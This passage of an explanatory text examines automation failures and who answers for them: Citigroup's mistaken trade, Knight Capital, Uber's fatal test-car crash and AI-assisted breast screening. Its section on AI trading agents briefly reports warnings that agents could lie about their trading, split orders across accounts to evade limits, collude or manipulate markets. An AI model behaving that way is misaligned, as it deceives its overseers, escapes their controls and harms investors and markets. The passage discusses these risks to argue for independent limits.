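At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard limits and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without reading the whole list. A last window then showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

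| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader released the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders at once | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended others during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
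| Citigroup actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only a small part of the $189 billion that entered its trading algorithm, partly because the algorithm was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the start of the sale.

The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and another desk was covering. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were ringing other trading desks and checking the newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

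The trader had noticed at 09:07, when a separate risk screen showed a large and fast-growing position in the wrong direction. The trader tried several times to cancel and succeeded at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million.

| | Loss per minute | Time to notice | Time to stop | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | $10.2 million | almost none | about 45 minutes | over $460 million |
| Citigroup | $3.5 million | about 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | $48 million |

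Knight's staff saw the problem early but could not stop it, so a better off switch would have helped them far more than Citigroup's trader, who was able to stop the trading but took ten minutes to notice the problem.

### Hard limits against soft warnings

Citigroup's soft warnings were strict enough to flag the mistaken order. One applied to any basket of shares worth more than $100 million, so the intended order of $58 million would not have triggered it. It did appear for the mistaken one, but without the order's value because of the missing data, and the trader dismissed it along with hundreds of others.

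Bad design seems to explain only part of the error. Nobody reads 711 lines, and the software did not require it. But the trader also clicked through the last window, which was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. A person who has just checked a figure and found it right is not looking for a mistake. Clearer warnings would probably catch some errors of this kind, but a firm shouldn't rely on them to stop an order that could ruin it. This one case doesn't prove that traders always ignore warnings, because regulators' notices don't cover traders who read a warning and cancel the order.

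The hard limits worked as set but covered too little. The main one blocked any order for more than $2 billion of a single stock. The average order in the mistaken basket was for about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. London had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, though Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added a basket limit in London 11 days after the accident and cut the limit for single stocks to $250 million.

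Even a $4 billion limit, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, leaves the trader to catch many errors. Someone who typed one zero too many would order a sale of $580 million, well below the limit, and see only soft warnings. A $100 million limit would catch that error but also block large orders that clients want.

A firm can escalate orders that fall between a hard limit and a warning to a second person. In 2018 a Citigroup order with no price limit pushed up the price of a share and cost the firm $2.7 million. The firm told the PRA that traders would in future need a senior desk head's approval for such orders. Someone who did not type the order is more likely to notice a mistake in it, unless they have hundreds of others to approve. A firm can therefore block orders that nobody could have a good reason to place, require a second approval for very large ones, and show a warning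 for those that are merely unusual.

### What the rules require

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, less than two years before Knight's accident. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, duplicate orders, and orders that are plainly wrong in price or size. In effect, the rule requires a hard limit. Knight's screen showed a position only after the trades had happened, so it could not prevent them. The SEC (2013) enforced the rule for the first time in its case against Knight.

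Since January 2018, European Union law has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders at every exchange they use. Britain kept the requirement when it left the EU. A kill function shortens the time it takes to stop, but somebody still has to notice the problem and decide to use it. It also cannot undo completed trades, so Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares if it had used one after 20 minutes.

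British rules also require trading firms to have systems that prevent mistaken orders. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks and the largest investment firms since 2016, each firm must record which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects that record to include algorithmic trading. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they have to show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

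Fixing limits in advance is a sensible way to divide responsibility when the machine is too fast to supervise. Nobody can fairly hold a manager to account for each of four million trades, but a manager can explain why a limit was set at $2 billion, when it was last reviewed and why the New York desk had a limit that London lacked.

The American rule is similar in that it requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the accident, but it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that he had believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him first. The reviews behind these nine signatures had largely listed the existing controls and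 confirmed that they worked, and none had covered what would happen if the router failed.

### Who paid

Knight bore its own trading loss, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 per cent of the loss. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

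In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Some other investors trading in those stocks got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and others got a better one.

Citigroup paid more in fines than it had lost on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA fined the firm for poor trading controls as well as the typing error. It had repeatedly warned the firm about these controls since 2018, and the firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

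None of these penalties fell on an individual. The SEC's order was against Knight alone, although the chief executive's certificate was one of the violations. Both British notices were against the firm, even though the Senior Managers Regime had been in force for six years by the time of the accident. Shareholders therefore bore the fines as well as the losses. Naming a responsible manager means that person can be asked for an explanation, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be punished.

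The regulators were right to concentrate on the firms rather than on the technician who missed a server or the trader who used the wrong field. People will always make mistakes of this kind, and neither of them had decided which limits the systems would enforce.

### When a limit does harm

A hard limit blocks any order that exceeds it, whether the order is a mistake or somebody has good reason to place it. If it blocks a trader who is selling shares to offset a risk, the firm keeps the risk and may lose money on it while someone gets the limit raised. Halts can also hurt other traders. Some firms continually offer to buy and sell, which lets others trade when they want to. If prices fall sharply and these firms' limits take them out of the market, sellers find fewer buyers and prices may fall further. If limits stop many firms at the same point, the fall could become a crash.

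Citigroup had faced a version of this problem with a control that suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved 5 per cent from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, a Citigroup desk raised the threshold to 15 per cent. At 5 per cent, the control would presumably have kept interrupting orders that had nothing wrong with them.

The desk's decision to raise the threshold from 5 per cent was defensible, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the mistaken order, the control suspended only eight stocks. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5 per cent, and Citigroup restored that threshold four days after the order. If the desk had raised the threshold for a month at a time, someone would have had to justify each extension.

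A firm can also compare the costs. Suppose needless halts happen 20 times a year and cost $100,000 each, for a total of $2 million a year. A loss the size of Knight's, $460 million, would average $4.6 million a year if it happened once in a century. On these invented figures the halts are worth having, and the case for them is stronger than the averages suggest, because a firm can survive 20 small losses a year but perhaps not one that large. If the halts cost $500,000 each, the firm would do better to look for a less sensitive limit.

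The firm's own calculation leaves out how its halts affect everyone else. A limit can reduce that effect by stopping only what has gone wrong. Citigroup's system suspended individual stocks and left the others trading. Knight needed to disconnect only one router, which handled roughly 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, and could have left the rest of its business running. The objection that halts affect others is much more serious when a halt covers a whole market.

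### AI agents as traders

Power Peg repeated one simple action, and a limit on Knight's total position would have stopped it. An AI agent that works out its own trading strategy could do harm in less obvious ways. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI agents in automated trading can "learn to cheat and learn to lie", according to *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company Basware.

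An agent could be dishonest about its trading, which is a good reason to keep the limit outside its control. A separate system that counts every order on its way to the exchange doesn't rely on the agent's reports. The limit also has to cover all the accounts the agent can use, or the agent could stay below it by splitting its orders among them. The same reasoning applies to agents in office software, where enforced permissions take the place of a trading limit.

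Bailey has also written that the most advanced AI models should be tested before and after release to ensure that human "intervention is both possible and effective", according to *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026). He was writing about AI in general, but the Citigroup case supports his point. The PRA found that the firm had tested its trading systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them. A firm cannot know whether its kill function works until it has tested it under realistic conditions.

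Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed trading in more detail in a speech in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports her view that people at firms are unlikely to be able to check everything an agent does, and that regulators may need better ways of assigning accountability. People already could not check each trade when Knight was making 1,500 a second, and with agents they are becoming unable to check the strategy behind the trades as well.

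Her larger worry was that many agents might react to the same event in the same way. Limits within each firm do little to prevent this. Suppose 50 firms each allow an agent to sell $100 million of shares, and bad news leads all 50 agents to sell the full amount at the same time. Together they would sell $5 billion, more than three times what Citigroup sold in 2022, without any firm exceeding its limit.

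Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets (UA.News, *Fed's Barr warns of AI risks to financial system*). A limit on order size would prevent neither, since colluding agents can do damage with orders of normal size.

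So far these are mostly warnings about what might happen. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports Breeden's view that investors still use AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out what makes agents move as a herd. They are also considering whether regulators need a switch to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

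Such a switch would stop the 50 firms that each keep to their own limit, but it would also stop every investor who urgently needed to sell for unrelated reasons, including those whose software was working properly. Regulators would have to settle in advance how far prices must fall before anyone may use it, who makes that decision and who may restart trading. If they left those questions until the day of a crash, losses would grow while they looked for answers, as Knight's losses grew while its technicians looked for the cause.

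## Uber's test car in Arizona: a person who watches the machine and answers for it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat. The software did all the driving, and her job was to watch it and take over in an emergency. A car moves slowly enough for a person to supervise it, whereas nobody could have checked Knight's 1,500 trades a second. Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on the operator as the main safeguard.

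### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. It reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car was travelling at about 44 mph when Herzberg crossed from its left, where there was no crosswalk. The car tracked objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

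| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, which it soon expects to continue along the next lane | |
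| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

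The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore lost the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

The software was also not designed to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian. Uber's operators regularly met people crossing this way and had practised avoiding moving dummies in training, so Uber knew the hazard was common, but it had in effect left the operator to deal with it.

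### Why the car did not brake

When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the second was up, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

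A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay would not have been enough. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph, or 63.4 feet per second. Police found that the car could slow by an average of 29.6 feet per second every second on that road. The distance it needed to stop was

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 63.4² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 68 feet.

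Full braking at that moment might have stopped the car just in time, or at least slowed it a lot before the collision. But Uber had capped the braking force and how quickly it could build up. With those caps, the car would have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph even without the one-second delay.

The car, a Volvo XC90, also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The brakes also had no rule for which command took priority if both systems sent one, a problem similar to the conflicting instructions over Überlingen.

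Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track and also found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would take priority.

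### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Other companies, including General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

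On the night of the crash, Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover about a third of a mile. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no input from her.

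The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the collision. Uber banned phones and told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. A camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after someone reported a possible breach. In these checks, between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a bonus for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

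A second person would have increased the attention on the road, but not doubled it. If two people each looked away 34 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12 per cent of the time (0.34 × 0.34). That share could have been higher, because the second operator also had a laptop to watch. The colleague's presence may have been the more useful protection, since few people would stream a television show with a colleague sitting beside them.

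### Why watching a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person must handle the situations the designers could not automate, with less practice. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can pay effective attention to a display where very little happens for only about half an hour.

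The Tempe route had little to keep an operator alert. Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. She could look away on trip after trip without anything bad happening. Research reviewed by the NTSB shows that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less effective.

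Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles on average and the operator misses one in 20 of them. The car crashes every 20,000 miles on average. Engineers then improve the software until it makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the operator relaxes and misses half of them. The car still crashes every 20,000 miles. These figures are invented, but they show why a company cannot assume that its test cars become safer as the software improves.

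To take over, an operator who looks up from a phone also has to find the hazard, work out where it is going and choose between braking and steering. Someone driving the car already knows most of this. Vasquez had about a second, and had only just begun to turn the wheel when the car hit Herzberg.

More recent research on ordinary drivers found similar results. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. The drivers learned the timing of its attention reminders and, between reminders, did more things other than driving. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that drivers can learn from reminders how long they may look away.

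Research on vigilance does not explain everything Vasquez did. She started the programme before the car reached a public road, so her attention cannot simply have faded after half an hour of watching. The NTSB called her distraction deliberate and also a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. These can both be true, because she chose to break the rule, but boredom and 73 uneventful trips probably made that choice easier. Uber should have expected some operators to do the same, since it had already caught 18.

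When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car and limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It capped test speeds at 25 mph, a speed at which it found no increase in false alarms.

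### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its testing programme in Arizona, Fortune (2019) reported. The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest.

Yavapai County's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The letter ended the criminal case against the company eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on how Uber had managed the testing.

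Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

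The charge against Vasquez had a reasonable basis, although it covered only one of the failures that led to the crash. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, and nobody could have reacted usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had told Vasquez to watch the road continuously, not to wait for an alert, and someone doing that would have had several times longer to react.

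The NTSB's criticism was much broader. Like the German investigators of Überlingen, it looks for causes and does not assign legal blame. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate protection against complacency. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in safety. The NTSB also cited as factors that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, probably impaired by methamphetamine, and that Arizona had not supervised the testing properly.

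Arizona placed fewer conditions on a test car with a person inside than on an empty one. A company testing without anyone in the car had to declare in writing that the vehicle could reach a reasonably safe condition if its software failed. A company with an operator on board did not have to submit anything. Like Uber, the state relied on the operator, but it did not ask how Uber kept her attentive. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state had not changed the rules for other companies by the time of the NTSB's report.

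### Does a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the things learning machines do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer knows how it should behave, and the operator controls it within those limits.
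3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
4. For some harm caused by such a machine, therefore, nobody is fairly responsible.

The third premise fits the Tempe crash poorly. Uber's engineers may not have been able to predict that the software would label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. But they had decided that it should discard an object's previous positions when its label changed, and that it should not brake hard to soften an impact. Uber could have changed both decisions before the crash, and did so afterwards.

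Another, more general objection to the first premise is that people can be responsible for releasing something they know they cannot predict. A man who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground is responsible for doing so, even though he cannot predict which child it will bite. A company that tests an unpredictable car on a public road is likewise responsible for the precautions it takes. Matthias's argument is stronger where a company has taken every reasonable precaution and the machine still does something nobody could have foreseen. Even then, the law can make the company pay compensation without finding it at fault, though that does not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

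### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had a different worry. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in a similar way and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

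1. In an automated system, many people and machines share control over the result.
2. After an accident, the public and the courts look for a person who was close to it and seemed to be in charge.
3. That person often had little control over what happened.
4. The operator therefore takes more blame than their control justifies, while the people who designed the system take less.

The criminal case followed this pattern closely. Prosecutors cleared Uber in a single sentence but spent more than four years pursuing the case against its employee. Companies can also encourage the pattern, as Amazon did when it attributed an outage involving its AI coding tool to "user error".

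But Vasquez had more control than Elish's third premise suggests. She could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel. Her duties were clear, her training had covered pedestrians crossing the road, and she was breaking a rule she knew. She would have fitted Elish's description far better if she had been watching the road and the car had swerved without warning.

Vasquez's responsibility does not reduce Uber's. Two people who carelessly leave the same gate open can both be fully to blame for the lost sheep. An organisation can also be responsible for choices that no single employee made, because it sets the budget, writes the procedures and can change them. Removing the second operator gave Uber more test driving from each employee, so the company should also have had to justify the added risk. The outcome in Arizona is troubling mainly because nobody else at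 Uber had to answer in a criminal court for their part, and less because Vasquez answered for hers.

### What a choice does to the feeling of responsibility

An organisation can make an operator's job safer by letting software remove dangerous options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also changes how responsible the operator feels. They recruited 280 people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone and analysed the answers of 274.

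Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. After 30 seconds a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later six actions appeared on the screen. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The researchers assigned people to four groups, in which a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the first nine rounds, the AI never removed the correct action. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

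In this experiment, people whom the software left with only one available action felt less responsible and made better decisions than those in the other groups. Neither felt responsibility nor performance differed significantly between people with two, four or six actions.

Participants could refuse the single action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusal was not a real choice because it could not save the drone. They warn designers against adding such options just to make a person appear responsible. The same warning applies when officials approve a computer's decision but have no practical way to change it.

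The final round supports this warning more strongly than the researchers point out. No action could have prevented that crash, but people who could choose among several actions still felt more responsible than people who had only one. Giving an operator several useless options might therefore lead them to accept blame for something they could not have prevented.

The study measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. The participants were not trained operators, and nobody could be hurt. A sound also signalled when they should pay attention, so the experiment is weak evidence about hours of uneventful watching. Vasquez was in almost the opposite position, with full control of the car but no useful alert.

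Participants' views of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly with the number of actions, but those with one action rated the AI's responsibility differently from those with six. Participants were not asked about the company using the drone, the party most comparable to Uber.

### A jury divides the fault

A civil court can divide fault among the parties, which the criminal case in Arizona could not do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami did this for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it, with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

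Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

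Both drivers had looked away because of a phone, but the Florida jury could hold the driver mainly at fault and still make the manufacturer pay for its own part. The percentages were a judgement, and another jury might have chosen 80 and 20. They would also have mattered less in Tempe. McGee was Tesla's customer, but Vasquez worked for Uber, and an employer generally has to compensate people harmed by an employee's negligence at work. Uber could therefore have owed Herzberg's family for Vasquez's share as well as its own.

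The Florida verdict does not bind other courts. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set it aside, which left Tesla to seek a reversal on appeal.

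## Breast screening: software sorts the scans and doctors read them

Uber's operator had to stay alert while almost nothing happened. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, have a similar problem even without software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how radiologists in breast screening look at hundreds of X-rays a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. In Sweden, Germany and many other countries, two radiologists read each scan so that one can catch what the other misses, and a consensus meeting settles difficult cases. But screening programmes are short of radiologists, and a large Swedish trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers.

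### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. In one group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reported that the program also highlighted suspicious areas on the images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

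Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. In the table below, the rates of cancers found at screening come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the numbers of readings come from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

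| | With AI, one or two radiologists | Without AI, two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers. False alarms stayed at about 15 per 1,000 healthy women in both groups.

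The trial didn't prove that the new method reduces interval cancers. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer than the group screened with the old method, but the margin of error ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The new method still passed the test, because the researchers had decided beforehand to accept it if it led to no more than 20 per cent more interval cancers.

Screening also found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and those women had treatment they did not need. The expert panel thought the benefit was genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph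 nodes. That is encouraging, but finding fewer cancers in the same women at later screenings would be better evidence. The same doubt applies to the rise in sensitivity. Sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), so every harmless cancer found at screening increases it.

The trial tested the sorting and the highlighting together. Removing the second radiologist from most scans is very unlikely to have helped find more cancers, so the gain probably came from the highlighting, or from readers taking extra care with scans they knew were risky.

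### When a second reading is worth its cost

In machine learning, a system that decides case by case whether to ask a human is said to use deferral. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, write the total loss from such a system as the harm done by wrong answers plus the cost of every human answer it asks for. To keep that total as low as possible, the system should ask a human whenever

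expected harm without the human − expected harm with the human > cost of asking.

MASAI used the software to ration the second reading, since one radiologist saw every scan anyway. A second reading prevents harm only if the woman has cancer, the first radiologist misses it and the second one catches it. It is therefore worth having when

p × m × s × H > c,

where p is the probability of cancer, m the share of cancers that the first radiologist misses, s the share of those that the second one catches, H the harm from a missed cancer in dollars and c the cost of a reading.

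All figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 scans, eight show a cancer. The software gives 100 scans a score of 10, including seven of the eight that show a cancer. The first radiologist misses a quarter of cancers (m = 0.25), and the second catches half of those missed (s = 0.5). A missed cancer costs $50,000 and each reading costs $10.

| | Scores 1 to 9 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 900 | 100 |
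| Cancers | 1 | 7 |
| Probability of cancer (p) | 0.11% | 7% |
| Harm prevented by a second reading, per scan | $6.94 | $437.50 |
| Cost of a second reading, per scan | $10 | $10 |

The scans that score 10 should get a second reading and the others should not. A second reading of the 900 low-scoring scans would cost $9,000 and prevent harm worth $6,250. With sorting, the radiologists do 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a cut of 45 per cent, which is close to the cut in MASAI. The example leaves out the healthy women whom a second radiologist would call back by mistake. Counting them would make a second reading of the low-scoring scans even less worthwhile.

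As with the online shop's refunds, the answer depends on a figure that somebody has to choose, in this case the cost of a missed cancer. If that cost is more than $72,000, every scan in the example should have two readers. Whenever a hospital decides which scans only one doctor will read, it implies a price for a missed cancer, even though it may not want to set one.

### How the threshold moves

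A second reading is worth its cost when the probability of cancer is higher than the cost of the reading divided by m × s × H. In the example this threshold is 10 ÷ (0.25 × 0.5 × 50,000), or 0.16 per cent. But sorting the scans can change the figures in the formula.

Second readers now see only the hard scans. These take longer to read, and a second radiologist may well miss a cancer that the first missed on a confusing image. If a second reading of such a scan costs $20 and catches only a fifth of the missed cancers, the threshold rises to 0.8 per cent. A hospital that measured its doctors on ordinary scans would set the threshold too low and pay for second readings that achieve little.

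Sorting can also lower the threshold for a second reader. Only one in 900 low-scoring scans shows cancer, so the radiologist who reads them alone may become less alert, as Bainbridge would have predicted. If she misses half of the cancers instead of a quarter, the threshold falls to 0.08 per cent. The low-scoring scans, with a cancer rate of 0.11 per cent, should then have a second reader after all.

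The software's risk estimates may also be wrong. Suppose the 900 low-scoring scans contain two cancers instead of one, perhaps because the hospital has bought new scanners. The threshold for the true risk is still 0.16 per cent, but the software now reports half the true risk, so the hospital should call for a second reader whenever the reported risk is above 0.08 per cent. Because a radiologist still reads every scan, the hospital can notice the error from the cancers she finds among the low scores. If the software cleared those scans without a radiologist, the hospital could notice the error only after women fell ill.

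A software update can have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. A rule that sends every scan with a score of 10 to two radiologists would therefore work differently after the update, even with the same wording. Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so a lower score does not rule out cancer.

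### Why a good prediction may not help a doctor

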